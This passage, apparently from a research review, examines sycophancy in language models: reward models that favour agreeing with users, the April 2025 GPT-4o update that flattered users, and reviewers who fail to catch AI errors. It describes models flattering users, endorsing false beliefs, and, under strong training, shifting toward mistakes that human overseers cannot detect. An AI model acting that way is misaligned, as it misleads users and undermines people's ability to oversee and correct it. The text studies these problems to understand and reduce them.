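A single wrong suggestion from the user therefore overturned a correct ranking in about a quarter to nearly two thirds of cases. DeBERTa's errors look more like a general loss of accuracy than agreement with the user, since it had ranked all of these questions correctly before but ranked only 60% of them correctly once the user suggested the correct answer. The AllenAI model shows agreement most clearly, because its rankings nearly always match the user's suggestion when it is correct and usually match it when it is wrong.

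### Other explanations for a positive gap

Best-of-N gives good evidence that a reward gap changes behaviour, but no evidence of how the gap arose. Nobody recorded what the raters whose comparisons trained these reward models believed, and several other causes would produce the same gap.

Shapira and colleagues produced responses using instructions to support the user. These instructions probably made the responses warmer and more assertive, and reward models may score that style highly whatever the content. The researchers acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or tone. Fein's group avoided most of it by scoring short answers, and still found that reward models sided with mistaken users.

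The preference for agreement may also come from something other than human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from a list of named behaviours, each with its own weight, so anyone can see what it favours. Gemma, a Google language model, made the comparisons by judging responses against the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Gemma may have learned this preference earlier from human writing or ratings, but no human rater with a misconception chose the responses.

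Human raters' working conditions, as well as their beliefs, may bias their comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work for long periods under stressful conditions may start to favour different responses, such as more emotionally validating ones. This is still a hypothesis, though the paper includes a plan for testing it. If most raters' preferences shifted in the same direction, collecting more labels would not remove the bias, just as it would not correct a shared misconception.

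Much of a model's sycophancy may also be present before any reward is used to train it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on each training stage of three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine comparisons was about +0.3 points. After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training.

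These results are compatible with the derivation, which predicts little change when a model already agrees almost every time. SmolLM3 sided with users' stated opinions 92% of the time both before and after preference training. The results are weak evidence about human raters, since at least the OLMo 3 comparisons came from AI systems. The measured effect also depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo 3 give up correct answers 3.3 points more often, whereas Blank and colleagues, using simpler challenges, found a rise of 20 points in the same model family.

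Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile such findings. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from freshly pretrained to released, and measured how far a wrong suggestion moved the log-odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one. They separately measured how strongly the model favored its own answer beforehand, since a model can change its answer less often simply because it started out more certain.

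They found that every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The pretrained models mostly did not give up an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. Giving up an answer is therefore the better place to look for an effect of biased rewards, although supervised fine-tuning could also produce this behaviour.

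### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues propose a comparison that would bear more directly on raters' beliefs. They conjecture that author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, makes rewards and policies more sycophantic. If self-agreement contributes much to the gap, they reason, the gap should be largest under this arrangement, because that person holds the belief in question and a separate labeller often doesn't.

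The worked example makes the conjecture more precise by showing that the predicted difference depends on how common the misconception is. If 5% of independent raters share it, the agreeing response wins 32.5% of their comparisons, for a gap of −0.73. Prompt authors would produce a gap of 1.386, so switching from independent raters to authors would turn a reward for correction into a strong reward for agreement. If 90% of independent raters share the misconception, their gap is 1.10 and the switch adds less than 0.3. A test that used only popular myths might therefore find almost no difference between the two groups even if the conjecture were true.

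There are also reasons to doubt it. If the gap comes from user-agreement, who wrote the prompt doesn't matter. And people who ask a question because they are unsure of the answer may welcome a correction more than a stranger role-playing as them would.

Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture. The preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined offer only a rough hint, which doesn't favour it. The overall margin for agreement was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, where the ratings are author-coupled, than in HH-RLHF. But HH-RLHF's workers were playing the user, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

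A better design already exists in research on social chatbots. *Online vs Offline* (2024) had outside annotators read and rate conversations that the human participants had already rated themselves. Only the judge changes, which is what a test of the conjecture needs. The study examined whether outsiders' ratings can replace participants' own and did not involve false beliefs, so it would have to be repeated with prompts that state common and rare misconceptions. OpenAI has already used author-coupled ratings from ordinary users in training the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

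## Users rating chatbots that agree with them, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response are rating an answer to their own prompt. OpenAI used these ratings in training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

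A user's click on a rating button carries less information than a paid rater's comparison. The user usually sees only one response, so if it agrees with them, they can't choose one that corrects them instead. The ratings come only from users who choose to click, and a click doesn't show whether they found the response true or just pleasant.

### What changed in training

The details come from two OpenAI statements, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* of 29 April 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* of 2 May. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

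The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

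An added signal can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly the same. Suppose that, on prompts stating a false belief, the primary signal scores corrections 1 point above agreeing responses, while the clicks score agreeing responses 1.5 points above corrections. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the formula from the previous section gives these results:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on clicks | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 3 |
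|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −1.00 | 14% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | −0.25 | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | +0.25 | 35% | 48% |

OpenAI's statements don't give the real weights or gaps, so these numbers are only an illustration. In this example, training begins to reward agreement once the clicks have more than 40% of the weight. Even at 30%, a strongly trained model agrees with false beliefs about eight times as often as it would without the clicks.

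### The checks that missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and has experienced staff talk to the model. It also runs A/B tests, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users.

The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but that test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get.

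Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It spent the following two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

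User feedback therefore seems to have helped both cause the problem and expose it. People may rate a single flattering response highly and still object to a chatbot that flatters them all the time. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would introduce an optional trial phase for some releases and give more weight to hands-on testing and to long-term satisfaction in user feedback. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help reduce flattery that users grow tired of. It may help less with false beliefs, since someone who believes the brain myth could stay satisfied with their exercises for years.

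### What the episode leaves open

The episode is good evidence that a change in rewards can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the click-based signal was responsible. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and reported no test in which it removed only that signal.

There is even less evidence that confirmation bias influenced the clicks. Besides flattery, OpenAI listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions among the update's faults. These concern feelings and plans more than beliefs about facts. Users may have clicked thumbs-up because a response was warm or praised their work, and OpenAI did not report in its statements what those users believed. To find out how people judge a chatbot that shares their views, researchers need to know those views beforehand.

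### Agreeing chatbots seem unbiased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In one experiment, 1,083 Americans said how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, both before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm some people's views and to question other people's. Another group discussed gun control with GPT-4o when it had no special instructions, and a control group talked with it about cats and dogs.

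Another 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. Across the experiments, people preferred the agreeing chatbots to the disagreeing ones. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased.

People were partly right to call the disagreeing chatbots biased, because those chatbots had instructions to challenge the user. But the agreeing chatbots also had one-sided instructions, and people mostly failed to notice. This resembles the double standard in the death-penalty experiment, except that here people applied it to the source as well as the evidence. The Bayesian calculation for that experiment showed that prior belief can make it reasonable to trust a source that agrees with you. That justification seems weaker here, because a reader can notice that a conversation covers only one side without knowing which side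 is right.

The effects on opinions were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, a result the researchers had not expected.

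In the remaining experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had some chatbots give facts and others only validate or disagree. Among the chatbots that gave facts, those that agreed with people left them with more extreme attitudes than those that disagreed. There was no such difference among the chatbots that gave no facts. People's enjoyment depended mainly on validation rather than facts.

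The qualities people enjoy in an agreeing chatbot therefore differ somewhat from those that change their minds. If users click thumbs-up mainly because a response validates them, training on those clicks could produce a warmer model that does little to strengthen their beliefs. A model that also learns to select facts in the user's favour would be more dangerous.

### Higher ratings for taking the user's side

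Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured ratings of response quality directly in three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

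People rated the affirming replies higher in quality, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and 0.46 points for the real ones. In the real conversations, those who received affirmation also rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right. They were less willing to repair the relationship and more willing to use the chatbot again.

If the two groups in the live-chat experiment were equal in size, the published confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. A randomly chosen rating of the affirming chatbot would then be higher than one of the disapproving chatbot about 59% of the time. The more agreeable response also won 59% of untied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The exact match is a coincidence, but both the ratings and the comparisons suggest a modest preference for agreement that a reward model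 could easily learn.

A friendly tone doesn't seem to explain the result. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality, and people preferred the affirming reply either way.

The researchers compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral condition, because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The ratings may therefore partly reflect people's dislike of being told they were wrong, rather than a desire for agreement.

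The experiments also provide weak evidence against the author-coupling conjecture, the idea that rewards become more sycophantic when people judge responses to their own prompts. If holding the belief oneself mattered most, the preference should have been strongest for real conflicts, but it was stronger for imagined ones, where people only played the part of the user. The evidence is weak because a single reply to an invented story differs in many other ways from a long chat about one's own life.

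### Approval compared with accuracy

A dispute between friends often has no agreed answer, so these ratings can't show how approval relates to accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured approval and accuracy for the same chatbots. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their standing instructions. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective version put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version supported the user but could still point out mistakes, and the strongly sycophantic version agreed even at the expense of the facts.

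The researchers tested each version on general-knowledge questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the TruthfulQA test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then rated that version on five-point scales.

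| Version | General knowledge | TruthfulQA after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but the objective version, which kept to its correct answers best, got the lowest ratings. People also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. A reward based on these ratings would train a model to be less like the objective version.

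Ratings did not differ significantly between the baseline and either sycophantic version. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, so people may not notice or care about further agreement. The experiment could also have missed small differences, since it had only about 50 people for each version.

The ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. They came from discussions of policy, where the chatbot had few chances to be plainly wrong, and the accuracy scores came from a different task. The instructions affected tone as well as agreement, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it.

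In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails and got feedback on their drafts. Those who used the objective version added more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality.

### A balanced chatbot can earn as much trust

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that users do not always favour a chatbot that takes their side, although the experiments above might suggest that they do. In the study, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One chatbot, built on the older GPT-3.5, always supported the participant's view, another always opposed it, and a third gave one argument for it and one against.

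| Chatbot | Average trust (1 to 7) | Participants who changed their stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Supporting | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

Trust here included how credible and objective the chatbot's advice seemed. The balanced chatbot scored 0.32 points higher than the supporting one, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of fewer than 30 people. But both scored significantly higher than the opposing chatbot. People seem to have penalised constant opposition more than they rewarded constant support.

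Some of that distrust was reasonable. The opposing chatbot had to disagree with whatever the participant said, so it changed sides when they did, and two people complained about its inconsistency. Many other participants praised its reasoning. It also changed the most minds. Similarly, readers in Guess and Coppock's experiments responded to evidence they had rated poorly.

Few people base their identity on their views about the environmental effects of economic growth, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to religion or party politics. Still, a developer who relies on user ratings may be able to build a model that mentions the other side and that people trust.

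### Liking agreement and believing it

A user may click thumbs-up on a response that agrees with them because they enjoy agreement or because they think the response is more accurate. Only the second reason can involve confirmation bias in the strict sense, which occurs when the user gives the response more credit than its evidence deserves because it matches what they already believed.

Much of the research concerns how much users like agreeable chatbots. A user who approves of a response because it was comforting has not misjudged any evidence. Rathje's group found that validation drove enjoyment, and Naveed and Fain's clearest results were for respect and satisfaction. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found in five studies with 3,075 people that sycophantic AI immediately gave users emotional support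 and reassurance about their own worth.

The stronger evidence for confirmation bias comes from judgments of fairness and reliability. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as objective or honest when the chatbots had only repeated their views. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, describes a more direct case from a technical task for beginners. A chatbot told one participant that the problem was overfitting, meaning that a model had learned its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The participant still disagreed and rated the chatbot as unreliable because of that diagnosis. This is only one person, but the paper records the belief, the correction and the reason for the low rating.

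*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that participants who were asked directly rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than others. The difference was 2.32 standard deviations, large enough that a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. People can apparently recognise excessive agreement when a question draws their attention to it, but a thumbs-up button comes with no such question.

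Recognising sycophancy may not protect users from it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to an AI chatbot about real conflicts. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made it seem less objective and trustworthy. The label did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make peace. A warning might therefore lower users' ratings of sycophantic responses without reducing the influence of those responses on their beliefs.

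A developer could separate liking from belief by asking users both whether they liked a response and whether it was accurate, and paying them for correct judgments of accuracy. If the accuracy ratings showed no preference for agreement, the developer could train on those instead. If the preference remained, users would be misjudging the evidence, and asking a better question would not be enough to fix the reward.

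### How agreement could affect the next rating

If an agreeing chatbot makes people more certain of their beliefs, it also changes the beliefs they use to judge later responses. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even someone who reasons perfectly well can become more certain in this way.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, h*, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, d. The user then revises their belief in each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

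new belief in h ∝ P(d | h) × old belief in h

An unbiased chatbot draws its evidence d from the true distribution, so over many exchanges the user comes to favour the hypothesis that best matches reality. A sycophantic chatbot draws d from P(d | h*), the distribution of evidence one would expect if the user's hypothesis h* were true. The user doesn't know this and treats each reply as evidence about the world, so they grow more confident in whatever hypothesis they first suggested.

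Batista and Griffiths also prove that people learn nothing on average from such conversations if they put forward hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think them. Individuals become more certain, some of them of the truth and others of a mistake, but the average belief across the population stays the same.

In a simplified version of the argument, a user starts out 60% sure of the brain myth, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. The chatbot gives three supporting anecdotes, and the user thinks each would be twice as likely to turn up if the myth were true. The odds double each time, from 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12, and the user's confidence rises to 92%. But if the chatbot would have found supporting anecdotes whether or not the myth was true, they provide no evidence, and the user should still be 60% sure.

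To test the argument, the researchers had 557 people play a game based on a classic psychology experiment. Each player saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people in such games guess a narrower rule, such as numbers rising by two. Over three rounds, players told an AI agent their guess and how confident they were, and the agent showed them more sequences.

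| Sequences the agent showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players who used the ordinary model found the rule about one-fifth as often as those who saw random even numbers, and they ended up more confident. In a fifth version, the researchers told the agent to praise the player's thinking but didn't tell it which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of players found the rule. So flattery did no more damage than the default behaviour, which fits the finding by Rathje's group that selected facts, not validation, made attitudes more extreme.

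The game was abstract and the stakes were low. Discovery rates also did not differ significantly between players shown sequences chosen to fit their guess and players shown sequences chosen to contradict it. The comparison with random sequences is much clearer, though more players in the random-sequence group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating.

Such a change in belief can also change the user's next rating. Before the conversation, the user who is 60% sure of the myth reads a correction whose evidence is four times as likely if the myth is false. Their odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 / 4, so they see a 27% chance that the agreeing response is more accurate. After the three anecdotes, the same correction lowers their odds from 12 to 12 / 4, which leaves that chance at 75%. If users like this one choose responses as often as they believe them, the reward gap goes from −0.98 to +1.10.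 Training at β = 1 on the earlier ratings would lower a model's agreement with the myth from 30% to 14%, while training on the later ones would raise it to 56%. The more agreeable model would then talk with users again and collect their ratings.

Real conversations probably have much smaller effects than this. If certainty rose by only 4 points, about what Rathje's group measured, the user would go from 60% to 64% sure, and their chance of choosing the agreeing response would rise from 27% to 31%. The loop would then matter only if the effects of many conversations added up, and brief experiments can't show whether they do.

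Confirmation bias could speed up the loop, though the loop can start without it, because a biased user gives supporting evidence more weight than it deserves. *Technological folie à deux* illustrates this with simulated conversations in which a user starts out suspecting that colleagues deliberately left them out of lunch. The simulated user favours supporting evidence, the chatbot tends to agree, and the two can make each other more paranoid. Simulated users may be easier to mislead than real ones.

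Nobody appears to have followed the whole loop from a conversation to a changed rating to a retrained model. Researchers could test whether conversations change ratings by randomly assigning people to an agreeing or a balanced chatbot for several weeks, then having them rate new pairs of responses on the same topics. One study by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and used a sample representative of the US population, so an experiment of this length is practical.

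## Reviewers who check an answer the model has already given

A reviewer who must approve or reject an AI answer about surgery may have no opinion on the subject but still believe that the model is usually right. That belief may lead them to check too little, which is automation bias, and it may also cause confirmation bias in the checking they do.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each reviewed GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. The questions had two options each and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 75% of them correctly, and the researchers told the reviewers that it was usually but not always right.

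Reviewers used a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They set it before seeing GPT-4's answer, again after reading it, and once more after about 20 minutes of online research without other AI tools. About half of them received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. For example, the guidance for a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral included a suggestion to look up the exact meanings of two similar verbs.

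Reviewers with guidance chose the correct option 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, reviewers were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, which would have scored 75%. The study was a weak test of whether guidance can help, because subject experts thought that only 39% of the guiding questions for GPT-4's wrong answers would help a non-expert.

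On average, doing research made reviewers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports the same effect among the last 39 reviewers, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Many reviewers said they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Recchia and colleagues concluded that seeing the answer first appeared to cause confirmation bias.

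### What a careful reviewer would conclude

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so a reviewer may have good reason to become more confident in an answer that happens to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% sure of the model's answer. A search finds no contradiction for 90% of right answers and for 70% of wrong ones, because a layperson will miss most errors about surgery. If the reviewer finds none, Bayes' rule gives:

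P(right, given no contradiction) = (0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 79%

Rising confidence in a wrong answer therefore does not prove bias by itself, just as reasonable doubt could explain some of the ratings in the death-penalty experiment.

The reviewers' low accuracy isn't either. If this careful reviewer finds a contradiction, their confidence falls to 50% and they have to guess. They never have a reason to prefer the other option, so they are right 75% of the time, the same as someone who accepts everything.

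The freelancers' average confidence across all the wrong answers is harder to justify. The careful reviewer would be 79% confident in the 70% of wrong answers where they found no contradiction, and 50% confident in the rest. That averages 71%, which is lower than the 75% they started with. People who correctly judge how strong their evidence is should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers. The freelancers gained confidence, which suggests that many misjudged what they found.

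Confirmation bias would explain this. If the reviewer in the example overlooked two thirds of the contradictions, their average confidence in wrong answers would rise to 76%. But reviewers may also overrate their own research. A reviewer who wrongly expects to catch 60% of errors would be 87% confident after finding nothing, without favouring the model in any other way. The 12 wrong answers in the experiment may also have been unusually hard to refute, since the researchers had rewritten many questions so that a simple search wouldn't find the answer.

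As a control, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to see the model's answer either before or after searching, and compare their final confidence. Under Bayes' rule the order makes no difference, because the odds of 3 to 1 from the model's track record and the factor of 0.9/0.7 from the search multiply to the same result. People who overrate their research should do so in both groups, so if those who saw the answer first were more confident in wrong answers, the answer must have affected how they searched or how they read the results. To find out which, researchers could give two more groups the same fixed set of web pages, so that the groups could differ only in how they read them.

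The nearest thing to this control was a group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than the reviewers' did. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 reviewers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may therefore have lowered the best scores and raised the worst. But the group was very small, and people were not assigned to it at random.

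### Showing reviewers the evidence but not the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) came close to isolating the effect of an AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they had crowd workers check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. They also built an AI fact-checker, which judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it judged only 60.5% correctly, while a majority vote of unaided workers got 71.3% right.

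The researchers then gave workers different parts of the fact-checker's output on these difficult sentences. Workers relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing workers only the search results and quotations helped them when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the fact-checker rated the easier sentences and workers with this evidence rated the difficult ones. But the evidence stopped helping as workers gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to make their ratings worse.

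People can therefore make good use of evidence selected by an AI, at least for a while, if they don't see the AI's conclusion. The experiment can't show whether the verdict distorted how workers read the evidence or gave them a reason not to read it. The second explanation, automation bias, has some support from *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking. People with more trust in the AI agreed with it more often (correlation 0.43) and made less use of the evidence (−0.29). An explanation written by an AI may have a similar effect to a verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people accepted AI answers more often when they had such an explanation than when they had only the source document.

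### When deferring looks like good checking

Earlier results had been more encouraging. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a very simple method, letting people question the model in a chat before answering. On MMLU, a set of specialised exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored at most 66%, and people using the model scored 75%. On QuALITY, where people had five minutes to answer a question about a long story, the corresponding scores were 49%, 67% and 77%.

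These results came from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each. The participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which a real reviewer would not. Bowman and colleagues warned that people sometimes accepted confident false claims. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

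Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent more messages on the MMLU questions they got wrong (an average of 5.6) than on those they got right (4.5). The difference was larger in a replication with a stronger model. The researchers suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

Deferring to the model when unsure can produce a large gain without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model whenever they are unsure, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%. But if the model already correctly answers every question the person knows and still scores 65% overall, deferring when unsure also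 gives 65%, no better than the model alone. A better model is more likely to answer all of those questions correctly.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have asked more about harder questions. It also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where the number of messages made no difference. There, people could check an answer by asking the model for a quotation and searching the story for it. A layperson reviewing an answer about surgery has no equally quick way to check it.

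### What these judgments would teach a model

If developers used such judgments as training labels, the rise in confidence might matter less than it seems. The data usually include the reviewer's approval but not their confidence, so a reviewer whose confidence in a wrong answer rises from 75% to 79% still gives the same label. The effect on training depends more on which mistakes reviewers approve.

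Suppose a model's answers are right 75% of the time. Half of its mistakes are easy to refute with a search and half are hard. Reviewers approve 88% of right answers, 46% of the easy mistakes and 90% of the hard ones, which may fit people's expectations slightly better than a surprising truth does. These reviewers judge 74% of answers correctly, like the freelancers without guidance. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, the formula for how training reweights a model gives:

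| Kind of answer | Share before training | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 82% | 76% |
| Mistake that is easy to refute | 12.5% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Mistake that is hard to refute | 12.5% | 17% | 24% |

Light training helps by removing most of the mistakes reviewers can catch. Strong training loses most of that gain and nearly doubles the share of mistakes they can't catch. Reviewers would approve 88% of the strongly trained model's answers, up from 83% before training, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would see steady progress.

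The share of hard mistakes grows in the example because reviewers approve them slightly more often than right answers. If reviewers approved both equally often, the share would level off at about 14%, but more training on these labels still would not remove the mistakes. This could happen whether reviewers were biased or just unable to find the errors, so a developer would need better evidence or more expert reviewers, as well as less biased ones.

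### Beliefs about what the trained system can do

A reviewer's view of a model's ability may also affect how they compare two of its responses. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with self-driving cars. They reasoned that a skilled driver can take a short road along a cliff, but a clumsy one should take the longer road inland. Someone choosing which route to teach a car must therefore guess how well it will drive after training.

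The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of a car driving well, a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated drives. All the drives were legal, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for the cautious drives than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the researchers analysed only choices made with extremely high confidence. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that a belief can change a comparison, because the researchers induced the belief by random assignment and everyone judged the same kinds of drive.

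Preferring caution in a bad driver is sensible, so the result is not evidence of confirmation bias. But labels that depend on a belief about the agent's skill can mislead training if that belief is wrong. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid with cliffs while making random moves half the time. It scored −8.45 on average when the simulated labeller assumed it would make no errors, and −7.36 when the labeller knew its true error rate. Accurate beliefs did not always help. When the agent made random moves only 10% of the time, labels that assumed no errors gave the better result.

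Raters of chatbots might behave similarly. Someone who thinks a model is reliable could prefer a response that states an exact drug dose, while someone who doubts it could prefer one that refers the user to a pharmacist. The driving experiment didn't test this. The researchers recommend telling labellers about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them how the latest version behaves.

### Whether hearing both sides corrects a false belief

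If reviewers go wrong because they see only the model's case for its answer, showing them the opposing case might help. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each asked GPT-3.5 about four difficult questions. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. When the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

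The experiment recorded people's first guesses but did not select participants by their views on the subject. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who shared the scientific mainstream's views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned, which was correct about half the time. Judges gave their verdict and their confidence before and after each session.

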